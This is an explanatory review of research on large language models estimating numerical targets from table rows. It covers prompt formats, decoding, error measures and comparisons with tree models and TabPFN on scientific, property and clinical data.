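# Large language models as numerical predictors on tabular data: accuracy, reproducibility and self-explanation

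## What happens when a language model is asked for a number from a table?

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. *Large Language Models (LLMs) on Tabular Data* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reserves the name for networks with at least a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most people use them for text, but some also paste in rows of a spreadsheet and ask for a figure that the spreadsheet lacks, such as the price of a house or the strength of a beam.

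Predicting a numerical outcome (the target) from the other columns of a table (the features) is called regression. Much of the research on language models and tables deals only with classification, which is predicting a category, such as whether a borrower will default. A direct estimate is a number that the language model writes itself, without running code or calling another model.

The example here is an imaginary house with an area of 120 square metres and three bedrooms. It is 15 years old and sold for 300,000 euros. All the prices and probabilities given for it below are also invented.

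### From a row to text

A language model takes in text, so someone first has to turn the row into a string. Researchers call this step serialisation, and there is no standard way to do it. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) tried nine ways, including a plain list of names and values and a template that turns each cell into a sentence ("The area is 120. The age is 15."). *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) replaced the column names with numbered features, so the house would begin "Feature 1: 120". *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) used comma-separated values, the usual export format of spreadsheets, in which the house becomes "120,3,15".

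Some of these strings include the column names, and some include the units. All of them impose an order because text is sequential, but Fang and colleagues point out that a table's rows and columns can be reordered without changing its meaning.

The row then goes into a prompt, the full text that the model receives. For example, *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 20 scientific and engineering datasets. The prompt first describes the model as an expert in predicting the target. It then states the task, lists the features, and gives some rows with known outcomes, followed by the new row with one feature per line. It ends with the instruction "Return only a single numeric value" and a ban on explanations.

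The reply is also text, so a program has to find the number in it. Ma and colleagues strip out dollar signs and thousands separators, then take the first number in a short reply and the last number in a long one. Only ten of some 603,000 replies in their main experiment contained no number. The extraction rule is part of the predictor, since a rule that overlooks the comma in "290,000" will record a house price of 290.

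### From text to a number, piece by piece

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, but the way numbers are split depends on the model family. Qwen models and the early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*). So "290" is three tokens in the first group and one in the second. Longer numbers can be split in odd places. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o has to write 0.1875 as "0", ".", "187" and "5" (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025, *Just Because You Can, Doesn't Mean You Should*).

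The model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned from the contexts where the token appears. Dutulescu and colleagues argue that embeddings represent quantities poorly, because the embedding of "153" does not explicitly encode that it is one less than "154", and the distance between two embeddings does not reliably reflect the difference in value. Later layers of the network can still compute a number's magnitude from these embeddings, and evidence discussed below suggests that they do.

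To answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, one token is chosen and appended to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a stop signal. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, write the probability of a whole number, made of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_K$, as a product:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_K \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(t_k \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

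Here $x$ is the input, and each factor is the probability of one token given the input and the tokens already written. Song and Bahri trained small networks for this purpose rather than prompting a chat model, but the formula holds for any model that writes one token at a time.

Suppose the model has one token per digit and gives the price in thousands of euros. For the first digit, it assigns a probability of 0.55 to "2" and 0.45 to "3". The probabilities for the second digit depend on the first. For simplicity, the third digit is always "0".

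| First digit | Second digit | Price (thousand euros) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.55) | 8 (0.40) | 280 | 0.220 |
| 2 (0.55) | 9 (0.60) | 290 | 0.330 |
| 3 (0.45) | 0 (0.90) | 300 | 0.405 |
| 3 (0.45) | 1 (0.10) | 310 | 0.045 |

The model therefore has a distribution over prices, and the user sees one value from it, which depends on the decoding, the rule for choosing tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, here "2", then "9", then "0", so the answer is 290. The most probable price in the table, however, is 300. Greedy decoding misses it because it chooses "2" as the first digit without taking the second digit into account. The median of the distribution is 290 and its mean is 292.75, so 290, 292.75 and 300 are all defensible answers to what the model "predicts".

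The alternative to greedy decoding is to draw each token at random according to its probability. A setting named temperature controls how far the draw favours the likely tokens. At temperature $T$, a token with original probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T=0.5$ the first-digit probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 become about 0.60 and 0.40, and as $T$ approaches zero the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. This is why greedy decoding is usually called "temperature 0". Ma et al., Liu et al. and Vacareanu et al. use it for their main results, whereas Garnelo and Czarnecki keep the provider's default sampling. In principle greedy decoding returns the same number every time, but in practice it sometimes doesn't.

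Estimating the distribution of a model's answers usually requires asking the same question many times. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, drew 100 samples for each input to estimate the mean and median. Their inputs were time series, not table rows, but the model generates the number in the same way.

Some tokens in a number affect its value much more than others. In a three-digit price, a first digit of "2" limits the value to between 200 and 299, and each further digit narrows the range to a tenth of its size. But the model does not fix the length in advance. After "290" it may stop, or it may write another "0" and multiply the price by ten. Song and Bahri warn that a model can assign a tiny probability to an enormous value, and one such draw is enough to badly distort the average of a sample. Lowering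 the temperature makes these draws rarer.

The model writes a number one digit at a time, but much of the information about the whole number is present before the first digit. Piskorz and colleagues took the internal state of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, after it had read the input and before it had written anything. They trained a separate network to predict the number's order of magnitude from that state alone, and it was right more than 90% of the time.

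### Zero-shot, in-context examples and fine-tuning

A user can ask a language model for the price of the house in several ways. A zero-shot prompt contains only the description of the house and the request for a price, so any information the model uses about house prices must come from its training. The user can instead add in-context examples, which are rows with known outcomes, such as ten other houses with their sale prices. These examples do not change the model's parameters. They affect the answer only because they are part of the text that the model continues, so the user has to include them again in the next prompt.

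Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. A developer turns each house with a known price into a short text that ends with the price, then continues training the model on those texts. The resulting model can predict the price of another house without any examples in the prompt. "Few-shot" usually refers to putting a handful of examples in the prompt, but Hegselmann and colleagues use it for fine-tuning on a handful of rows.

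Fine-tuning came first. In 2022 Dinh, Zeng and colleagues, in *LIFT* (language-interfaced fine-tuning), converted table rows into sentences and fine-tuned GPT-3 and GPT-J on them for regression and classification, without changing either model's architecture. When a reply contained no readable number, they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.75 and retried up to five times, then used the average of the training data. TabLLM, released as a preprint later that year and presented at a conference in 2023, covered only classification. It used T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, and read off the probability of answer words such as "Yes" and "No". In 2024 Vacareanu and colleagues showed that regression did not require fine-tuning. They gave twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, up to about 50 made-up input-output pairs in the prompt, and the better models outperformed several standard statistical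 methods on some of the tasks. All of these models are now several generations old, and their scores are of historical interest. The 2024 set-up, with examples in the prompt and the temperature at zero, is still the usual one.

### How other predictors get their number

A conventional model works in two separate stages, fitting and applying. Linear regression, the simplest case, assumes that the price is a weighted sum of the features and searches for the weights that make the squared errors on the known houses as small as possible. The result might be

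price = 40 + 2 × area + 10 × bedrooms − 1 × age

in thousands of euros, which gives 295 for the house above. Every other house goes through the same formula, and anyone can check the sum by hand. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and gradient-boosted trees add trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Their functions are much harder to read, but they are still explicit functions that exist before the new house arrives. In a direct estimate no one ever writes such a function down.

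Language models also differ from linear regression in how training penalizes errors. Linear regression penalizes larger misses more heavily, whereas the standard training loss for a language model depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the right digit is "3", probability assigned to "4" is penalized just as much as probability assigned to "9". Dinh and colleagues attributed to this their fine-tuned models' failure to match the best conventional methods at regression.

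A tabular foundation model is somewhere between the two. The best known is TabPFN, which uses a transformer, the same type of network that underlies language models. Its developers pretrain it on a large collection of synthetic tables generated from randomly constructed models of cause and effect (*Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, 2026), not on next-word prediction. Like a language model with in-context examples, it takes the known houses and the new one and returns a prediction without any change to its parameters. But it takes in numbers as numeric values, and it produces the entire distribution of the answer in a single pass instead of digit by digit. The September 2026 version accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features, compared with 1,000 rows and 100 features for the first version, according to Prior Labs' technical report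 *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). TabICLv2 and TabFM are recent competitors. Tabular foundation models have now overtaken gradient-boosted trees, the default choice for tables for decades, on standard benchmarks.

Finally, a language model with access to a code tool can write a short program that loads the table and fits a random forest, then report the forest's prediction instead of its own. Liu and colleagues exclude this case because the language model then serves as a coding tool. Garnelo and Czarnecki also exclude it and study only what they call "pure inference mode", in which the model receives all the data in one message and replies once, without tools. Someone who pastes a table into a chat product with a code tool switched on may get either kind of answer and can easily overlook the difference.

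### Measuring the error

Judging any of these predictors means comparing its estimates with known outcomes on test rows, which were not used for fitting or included among the examples. Here are four houses, with prices in thousands of euros. The second is the house from before.

| House | Actual price | Always the mean | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 350 | 220 | 400 |
| 2 | 300 | 350 | 290 | 500 |
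| 3 | 400 | 350 | 430 | 600 |
| 4 | 500 | 350 | 460 | 700 |
| Mean absolute error | | 100 | 25 | 200 |
| Weighted absolute percentage error | | 28.6% | 7.1% | 57.1% |
| R-squared | | 0 | 0.94 | −2.2 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. Model A misses by 20, 10, 30 and 40, a total of 100 and an average of 25 per house. This measure is in the same unit as the target, so it is easy to understand but can't be used to compare errors on house prices with errors on, say, tooth diameters. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) allows that comparison by dividing the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the actual values, which here gives 100 / 1,400, or 7.1%.

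R-squared compares the predictor with a simple baseline, the mean of the actual values in the test rows:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is an actual price, $\hat{y}_i$ the estimate and $\bar{y}$ the mean price. For Model A the squared misses are 400, 100, 900 and 1,600, or 3,000 together. For the mean they add up to 50,000. R-squared is therefore 1 − 3,000 / 50,000 = 0.94. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always answers 350 scores 0.

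Despite its name, R-squared can be negative, because a predictor can do worse than always guessing the mean. In linear regression, it stays between 0 and 1 when the fitted line is scored on the same rows that produced it, but it can fall below 0 on new rows. Model B puts the four houses in the right order and gets the differences between them right, but each of its estimates is 200 too high. Its squared errors add up to 160,000, which is 3.2 times the total from guessing the mean, so its R-squared is 1 − 3.2 = −2.2. A zero-shot estimate is prone to this kind of error because no example in the prompt shows the local price level. The median R-squared that Ma and colleagues found without examples was below zero.

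Which value to report from the model's distribution also depends on the error measure. Song and Bahri recall the standard result that the median minimises the expected absolute error and the mean minimises the expected squared error. If the distribution for the house is right, the best answer is 290 for absolute error and 292.75 for squared error.

R-squared depends on the spread of the actual values in the test rows as well as on the predictor. Suppose the four houses had sold for 340, 345, 355 and 360, and Model A had missed by the same 20, 10, 30 and 40. Its mean absolute error would still be 25 and its WAPE still 7.1%, but the squared errors from predicting the mean price for every house would total just 250, and R-squared would drop from 0.94 to −11.

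## How accurate are the estimates compared with conventional models?

A fair comparison gives every model the same known rows and the same new rows to predict. Ma and colleagues made such a comparison in November 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. The language models were clearly more accurate than the conventional ones with five known rows, and about equally accurate with 100. Results from property valuation and medicine are less favourable to language models, though some of these results come from weak models or tiny samples.

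### Twenty scientific datasets

The 20 datasets cover nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry, biomedicine and city transport. Each has 113 to 821 rows and 4 to 30 features. For each dataset, Ma and colleagues set aside about 50 rows for testing and used up to 100 of the remaining rows as examples. The language models received these examples in the prompt, while the conventional models were trained on them. The researchers repeated the whole procedure five times with different random draws. They also tested the language models without examples, which isn't possible with conventional models.

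Ma and colleagues compared the language models with seven other models. The three strongest were TabPFN-3, a random forest and XGBoost, a popular implementation of gradient-boosted trees. They tuned the random forest and XGBoost separately for every dataset, draw and number of examples, trying 50 settings each time. The other four were ordinary linear regression, a variant called ridge regression, a Gaussian process (which fits a smooth function to the known rows) and CARTE, a neural network that also uses column names.

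This table gives the median R-squared across the 20 datasets:

| Number of examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.286 | 0.415 | 0.638 | 0.794 | 0.875 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.841 | 0.429 | 0.580 | 0.769 | 0.828 | 0.871 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.630 | 0.417 | 0.609 | 0.806 | 0.863 | 0.917 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −0.272 | 0.189 | 0.497 | 0.728 | 0.809 | 0.805 |
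| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.085 | 0.177 | 0.436 | 0.684 | 0.754 | 0.767 |
| **Five language models, pooled** | −0.335 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.745 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| TabPFN-3 | – | 0.015 | 0.236 | 0.657 | 0.825 | 0.908 |
| Tuned XGBoost | – | −0.008 | 0.250 | 0.677 | 0.773 | 0.865 |
| Tuned random forest | – | −0.066 | 0.247 | 0.528 | 0.747 | 0.828 |
| **These three, pooled** | – | −0.081 | 0.227 | 0.605 | 0.777 | 0.846 |
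| Linear regression | – | −2.643 | −0.540 | 0.130 | 0.423 | 0.539 |

The pooled rows take the median over all models in a group within each dataset, then the median over the datasets, so they are not averages of the rows above them.

Without examples, the language models did worse than a constant guess at the mean of the test rows. This was partly because the overall level of their estimates was wrong, but they also mostly failed to tell high values from low ones. If only the level had been wrong, subtracting a constant would have corrected the estimates, as it would for the imaginary Model B of the previous section, which overestimated every house price by 200,000 euros. Ma and colleagues computed the R-squared that the zero-shot estimates would reach after the best possible straight-line correction, and the median was only 0.107.

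Given five examples, the language models' pooled R-squared rose to 0.346, and their weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) fell from 66.0% to 31.7%, compared with 45.4% for the conventional models. The language models had a higher R-squared than the conventional models on 19 of the 20 datasets, or on 17 when Ma and colleagues compared the two groups draw by draw.

That lead is over very weak baselines, because five rows are too few to fit almost any model. XGBoost's R-squared of −0.008 is about what a user would get by reporting the average of the five rows every time. Linear regression has one weight per feature plus a constant, so on these datasets it has at least as many numbers to determine as it has rows. It can then match the five known outcomes exactly and still be far off on the next row, which explains its R-squared of −2.643.

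By 100 examples, the gap had closed, with the language models slightly ahead on R-squared (0.865 against 0.846) and slightly behind on WAPE (12.6% against 10.9%). At this point, the choice of individual model matters more than the choice between language and conventional models. TabPFN, with an R-squared of 0.908, was level with Claude Opus 4.5 and just below Gemini 3 Flash, while Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were below all three of the main conventional models. Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly improved between 50 and 100 examples, whereas TabPFN was still improving. The table doesn't show how the models would compare at 1,000 rows, but the trends favour TabPFN.

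All these figures come from models that answered immediately, with extended reasoning switched off. In a separate run with five examples, Ma and colleagues let the models write up to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering and found no substantial improvement.

The language models may have seen some of the datasets in training, but six of the 20 became public only after the training cutoffs of all five models. On these six, with 100 examples, the language models scored between 0.761 (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 0.902 (Claude Opus 4.5), and the three main conventional models between 0.828 and 0.851, so the two groups also performed about equally on new data. However, three of the six consist of June 2026 records from bike-share and bus services that have published such data for years, so the models may have seen earlier records from the same services. On the other three, which are new laboratory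 or engineering datasets, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.930 and TabPFN 0.837, although TabPFN had the lower WAPE (5.2% against 5.8%). Three datasets are too few to rank the models, but they make it hard to attribute the whole result to memory.

### Property and company values

*MacroLens* (Trirat, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models for the monthly rent and sale price of 1,000 US properties. The prompt gave the location, floor area, bedrooms, year built and similar details, but no examples. The conventional models were a random forest and LightGBM, another implementation of gradient-boosted trees, both trained on other addresses in the same collection of 139,855 records. The simplest baseline was the median for the metropolitan area.

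The error measure here is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the average of the absolute errors, each as a percentage of the actual value. A given percentage error therefore counts the same for a cheap house as for an expensive one.

| Method | Rent, MAPE | Sale price, MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.8% | 184.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.9% | 199.5% |
| Qwen-3.5 (27B) | 24.9% | 168.3% |
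| EXAONE-4.5 | 25.5% | 183.1% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 31.3% | 154.8% |
| Median of the metropolitan area | 33.4% | 126.2% |
| LightGBM | 33.6% | 76.8% |
| Random forest | 35.3% | 78.3% |

All five language models were more accurate on rent, four of them by a clear margin, but less accurate on sale prices. The language models and the local median both had average errors above 100% on sale prices, which is worse than answering zero for every house. An estimate that is too low can't miss by more than 100%, so gross overestimates must have raised these averages.

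One possible explanation is that the recorded prices are old. The inputs include the date of the last sale and the years since then. If the target is the price at that sale, a conventional model can learn from thousands of records how price depends on the date, whereas a language model given no examples may predict a price closer to today's value. Trirat and colleagues do not test this.

The rent result also deserves somewhat less weight, because neither LightGBM nor the random forest beat the local median, which requires no learning. Trirat and colleagues deliberately ran every method with its default settings, and a tuned model might have done better. Still, GPT-5.1 beat the local median by more than ten percentage points without seeing any local rents.

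With examples in the prompt, language models do much better on prices. Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, tested GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models on 1,000 homes in each of four markets. For every home they put ten others with known prices in the prompt, half of them chosen for being nearby and half for having similar features. LightGBM, again with default settings, learned from the full training data, which ranged from 12,914 homes in King County (the area around Seattle) to 174,135 in Flanders. They also included a nearest-neighbour method that estimates the price directly from ten homes chosen in the same way. The figures are again MAPE:

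| Method | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.1% | 34.4% | 18.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0% | 45.1% | 33.8% | 40.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 21.1% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 38.1% |
| LightGBM without coordinates | 23.9% | 31.4% | 19.4% | 24.3% |
| LightGBM | 13.8% | 26.3% | 15.6% | 10.6% |

LightGBM was the most accurate model in every market. The nearest-neighbour method is a more useful comparison, because picking ten comparable homes out of thousands is already much of what an appraiser does. GPT-4o-mini improved on that method in King County and Barcelona, barely improved on it in Flanders, and was less accurate in Beijing. Beijing prices rose strongly over the period. Adding coordinates also cut LightGBM's error there by more than half, which suggests that prices depend on location in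 a complicated way. Giving Llama 3.1 70B a short monthly report on the Beijing market reduced its error from 40.2% to 33.2%, still three times LightGBM's.

Geerts and colleagues tried twelve prompt designs in all. The best one for King County, a market report plus the ten nearest homes, reached 13.9% and so matched LightGBM. But a user would have to know in advance which of the twelve to choose, and the design that ranked best overall is the one in the table. All three language models are also old by now and were small or mid-sized when they came out. (Their price intervals were far too narrow as well.)

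The ten examples in the prompt come from a large table, so using ten examples doesn't mean that ten rows of data are enough. Anyone who has that table can also fit LightGBM.

Conventional models were also more accurate at valuing whole companies. Trirat and colleagues had both kinds of model estimate the market value of 1,324 listed US companies, most of them small, from accounting and economic data but no share prices. The random forest had a median error of 50.4% and LightGBM 53.3%. The best language model was Gemini 3 Flash at 61.3%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 66.2%. When the prompt also included eleven ready-made ratios, such as profit margins and debt relative to equity, all five language models became less accurate, while the accuracy of the two tree methods hardly changed.

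Some estimates were much further off than these medians suggest. GPT-5.1's root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, was about 16.5 trillion dollars in the version without the ratios. At least one of its estimates must have been off by that much or more, although the most valuable company in the dataset is worth about 41 billion. A few extra digits in an estimate are enough to cause such an error. A random forest can't make one this large because it averages values from its training data, so its estimates stay within the range of those values.

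### Clinical records

Most clinical comparisons test how well models predict a yes-or-no outcome, which is a classification task. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a model could score 1 even if every risk it estimated were twice too high. These results therefore apply only partly to numerical estimates.

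Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, predicted death and readmission, both for the hospital and for the intensive care unit, using MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital and intensive-care records. They kept a tenth of the patients for testing. Mistral-7B, given no examples, scored between 0.528 and 0.627 on the four outcomes, not far above guessing. XGBoost, using only how often each medical code occurred in a patient's record, scored between 0.713 and 0.868.

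Mistral-7B is too small to represent current language models, so the size of this gap is weak evidence of how they would perform. The study is useful because Gupta and colleagues also trained the same network on the hospital's records, first on the patient histories and then on the outcomes. After training, it scored between 0.775 and 0.932 and beat XGBoost on all four outcomes. The text histories evidently contained enough information for a good prediction, and the prompted model failed to use it.

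Larger models do better when prompted. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models the records of 3,228 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database, and asked whether each patient would die in hospital. They asked ten times per patient and took the share of "yes" answers as the risk. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached an AUROC of 0.760 and Qwen3-14B reached 0.693. The test was preliminary and compared only ways of prompting, and Gupta and colleagues' figures for XGBoost come from other patients, so the results do not show how far the prompted models were behind XGBoost. Jang and colleagues also trained a language model specially for such tasks, and it beat the best specialised network by 3.5% on a related measure averaged over five benchmarks. However, someone who pastes a patient's record into a chat window does not get this trained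 model.

Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, report that a random forest diagnosed coronary artery disease with 92.8% accuracy, while GPT and Gemini, in versions they do not name, scored between 60% and 80%. This comparison is very weak evidence. The language models classified only 30 patients, so Gemini's improvement from 60% without examples to 80% with 15 examples is a difference of six patients. With 24 of 30 correct, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The random forest was tested on a different and larger set, a fifth of 1,190 records, and received the table itself, whereas the language models received short medical reports that another model had written from it.

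Weak models are common in this literature partly for a technical reason. *From Many to Meaningful* (2026), a study of screening for chronic kidney disease, used LLaMA-3 8B, Qwen-3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. One reason for choosing them was that, unlike many other models, they expose the probabilities of individual tokens, from which a researcher can read off a risk directly. As a result, none of these four studies compares a leading model of 2026 with a tuned conventional model on a large sample. They give good grounds for not trusting a small prompted model to estimate a patient's risk, but much less evidence about the best models.

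### What decides the outcome

The number of labelled rows matters most. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of whether general models can replace specialised ones, describes the language models' advantage on tables as narrow and fading as labelled data accumulate. A language model starts with some information about how the quantity behaves, while a conventional model has to get it from the rows. This prior information helps a lot when there are only five rows. The data on 12,914 homes in King County already contain it, along with many local details that the language model lacks. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, conventional models overtook language models at around 50 to 100 rows, but the datasets had at most 30 features, and language models perform poorly on wider tables.

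Accuracy also depends on how much the training text contained about the quantity. Language models are well suited to estimating rents, because advertisements and articles about them are all over the web. Hospital outcomes depend more on local circumstances. *MedJev* (2026), a benchmark of zero-shot medical predictions, points out that a pretrained model may be useful where no local outcomes are available, but a model trained on local records can learn relationships specific to that population. Ma and colleagues' results only loosely support the link between accuracy and training text. Conventional models had the higher R-squared on the formation enthalpy of hydrocarbons, even with five examples, and the columns there are molecular descriptors whose names mean little. But the language models were ahead on the solubility of drugs in polymers, where the names are just as opaque.

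A model that knows the subject can still predict poorly if the exact target is unclear. "Price" can mean an asking price, a current valuation or what a buyer paid ten years ago, and a description of the house doesn't show which is meant. A few examples do, and they also show the usual range of values. This is probably part of why five example rows halved the error in Ma and colleagues' experiment. For the same reason, the poor zero-shot estimates of sale prices in *MacroLens* don't contradict the decent ones that Geerts and colleagues obtained with ten comparable homes.

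How accurate the estimates look also depends on the baseline. With 100 examples, the language models' R-squared of 0.865 is well above linear regression's 0.539 but below TabPFN's 0.908.

The debate largely began in 2024, when Vacareanu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could rival or outperform random forests and gradient boosting. In one test the models saw 50 examples with three unnamed features, only one of which affected the outcome, and that relationship was a straight line. Over 100 repetitions, Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, GPT-4 2.26, gradient boosting 2.58 and the random forest 5.32. Tree methods are poorly suited to this problem because they approximate a straight line in steps and need many rows to do it well. Linear regression is well suited to it and had an error of 0.12, lower than every language model. Vacareanu and colleagues reported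 all of this openly, and they also tested curved functions. On one that they had invented, a line with oscillations, eight of the ten best methods were language models. But the language models struggled on functions generated by random neural networks, and all the conventional methods ran with default settings.

The result was still surprising in 2024, because without column names the models could not draw on any knowledge of the subject. It shows that a language model can pick up a simple numerical pattern from a prompt, but not that it should replace a well-chosen regression method. The later experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that it should not, because without column names the newer language models they tested fell behind TabPFN from 25 examples onwards.

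Comparisons can also mislead when they omit a baseline. Tabula-8B, a language model trained specifically on tables, appeared to beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 percentage points in classification. *The Illusion of Replacement* later reported that the same underlying model, given ordinary instruction training without any tables, achieved 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy, so most of Tabula-8B's performance did not come from training on tables.

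The baselines keep improving, too. In Prior Labs' own rankings, TabPFN-3.5 is well ahead of TabPFN-3, the version that Ma and colleagues used. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), the report on a competing model from November, ranks that model first on eight benchmarks, ahead of TabPFN-3.5, but on six of them its lead over the best rival is within the statistical uncertainty. The language models that Ma and colleagues tested all date from February 2026 or earlier, so both they and TabPFN-3, which nearly tied at 100 examples, are already out of date.

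## What do the column names contribute, and what do the examples?

In a prompt with in-context examples, the column names let a language model draw on what it learned in training about, say, floor areas and house prices, while the examples show how the numbers in this particular table are related. Ma and colleagues separated the two by deleting the names. Their anonymised prompts presented each row as a bare list of values and called the target just a "target value", but kept the same numbers and the same examples in the same order.

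| Number of examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-squared with names | −0.335 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.745 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Median R-squared without names | −13.4 | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.762 | 0.825 |
| Gain from names | 13.1 | 0.343 | 0.236 | 0.163 | 0.087 | 0.040 |

Without column names or examples, the models had no information about what they were estimating. Five examples without column names were enough to show the general level of the target, which raised R-squared to about zero. But five rows contain little information about how each of up to 30 features affects the outcome. Column names help with this, because a model given the name "floor area" can predict higher prices for larger areas. With 100 examples, the rows contain most of this information.

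The names also account for the language models' lead at five examples. Without names, the language models' median R-squared was 0.003, no better than TabPFN's 0.015. But access to names isn't enough by itself. CARTE, the neural network in the comparison that also takes column names as input, gained at most 0.025 from them, and none of its gains was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Most of the benefit came from the feature names. With five examples, the feature names alone raised R-squared by 0.334, and the target name alone raised it by 0.063. Adding the target name to the feature names raised it by only another 0.009, probably because a model given feature names such as "floor area", "bedrooms" and "year built" can already infer that the target is a house price. Telling the models that the names were meaningful made almost no difference.

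Words inside the cells matter too. The anonymised prompts still contained entries such as "male" and "female", which reveal what a column is about. In a stricter version, Ma and colleagues replaced these entries with codes. Adding back the feature names then raised R-squared by 0.305. On the nine datasets that had such entries, restoring the original words raised it by a further 0.214.

### Wrong names and wrong scales

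Column names could help by revealing the general subject, the usual size of each quantity, or the role of each column. Ma and colleagues tested these possibilities by breaking the match between names and numbers, using five examples in every test.

| Prompt | What is wrong | Gain over anonymised columns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names | Nothing | 0.343 |
| Rescaled values | The size of the numbers | 0.234 |
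| Shuffled names | Which name belongs to which column | 0.046 |
| Names from another field | The subject | −0.063 |

Rescaling multiplied or divided each column by its own secret factor of between 5 and 31.6. A floor area of 120 square metres might become 1,200, but larger houses would still have larger numbers. Measured against anonymised prompts containing the same rescaled numbers, the column names kept about two thirds of their benefit, so knowledge of typical magnitudes accounts for roughly the other third.

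Shuffling keeps every name but attaches it to the wrong column, so a house's age might be labelled as its floor area. The names still indicated the subject, and the target's name was still correct. The gain of 0.046 is no larger than the gain from the target's name alone, so the misplaced feature names added practically nothing. Names are useful mainly because they show what each column contains.

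Column names from another field didn't help the models, but there is no good evidence here that they did harm. The median result was slightly worse with these names than with no names at all, a difference of −0.063. When Ma and colleagues compared results in pairs matched by dataset, model and random draw, the estimated difference was −0.010, with a confidence interval that included zero.

A drop in accuracy after shuffling column names may mean that the correct names helped or that the wrong names misled the model. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, therefore distinguish between content sensitivity, which is the difference in performance between correct and altered names, and predictive utility, which is the difference between correct names and neutral placeholders. They reanalysed TabLLM, a fine-tuned classifier from 2022. On a dataset of German loan applicants,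 its AUROC was 0.066 higher with correct names than with shuffled ones but 0.003 lower than with placeholders, so the entire 0.066 gap came from the harm done by shuffled names.

Ma and colleagues' main comparison is with removed names, so it mostly avoids this problem. But deleting the names also changes the layout of each row, so the stricter version uses placeholders such as "input variable 1" instead. Its gain of 0.305 is close to the original result. Sheem and colleagues found the same decline as data accumulate. Averaged over nine classification datasets, the utility of the names for TabLLM fell from 0.088 without labelled examples to 0.007 with 512.

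Names might also help a model recall a published dataset. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) compared original and masked names in classification, including on two synthetic datasets from 2025 whose records could not have been in the training data. It concluded that memory of old benchmark records was unlikely to be the only explanation for the effect of names.

### Retrieval or learning?

Researchers had argued for years about whether a model learns a new pattern from the examples in a prompt or whether the examples only draw out something it has already learned. Experiments in 2022 supported the second view, because replacing the correct labels in classification examples with random ones hardly reduced accuracy.

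Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, tested whether models making numerical estimates learn from the examples in a prompt or use them only as reminders. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B up to three features and up to 100 examples from each of three datasets, which covered university admission chances in India, medical insurance costs in the US and used car prices. One version of the prompt kept the column names but replaced the known outcomes with random numbers that had a realistic average and spread. This version gave the worst estimates of all, and adding more such examples made them worse still. Random outcomes should have done little harm if the examples were only reminders, so the models were learning from the outcomes.

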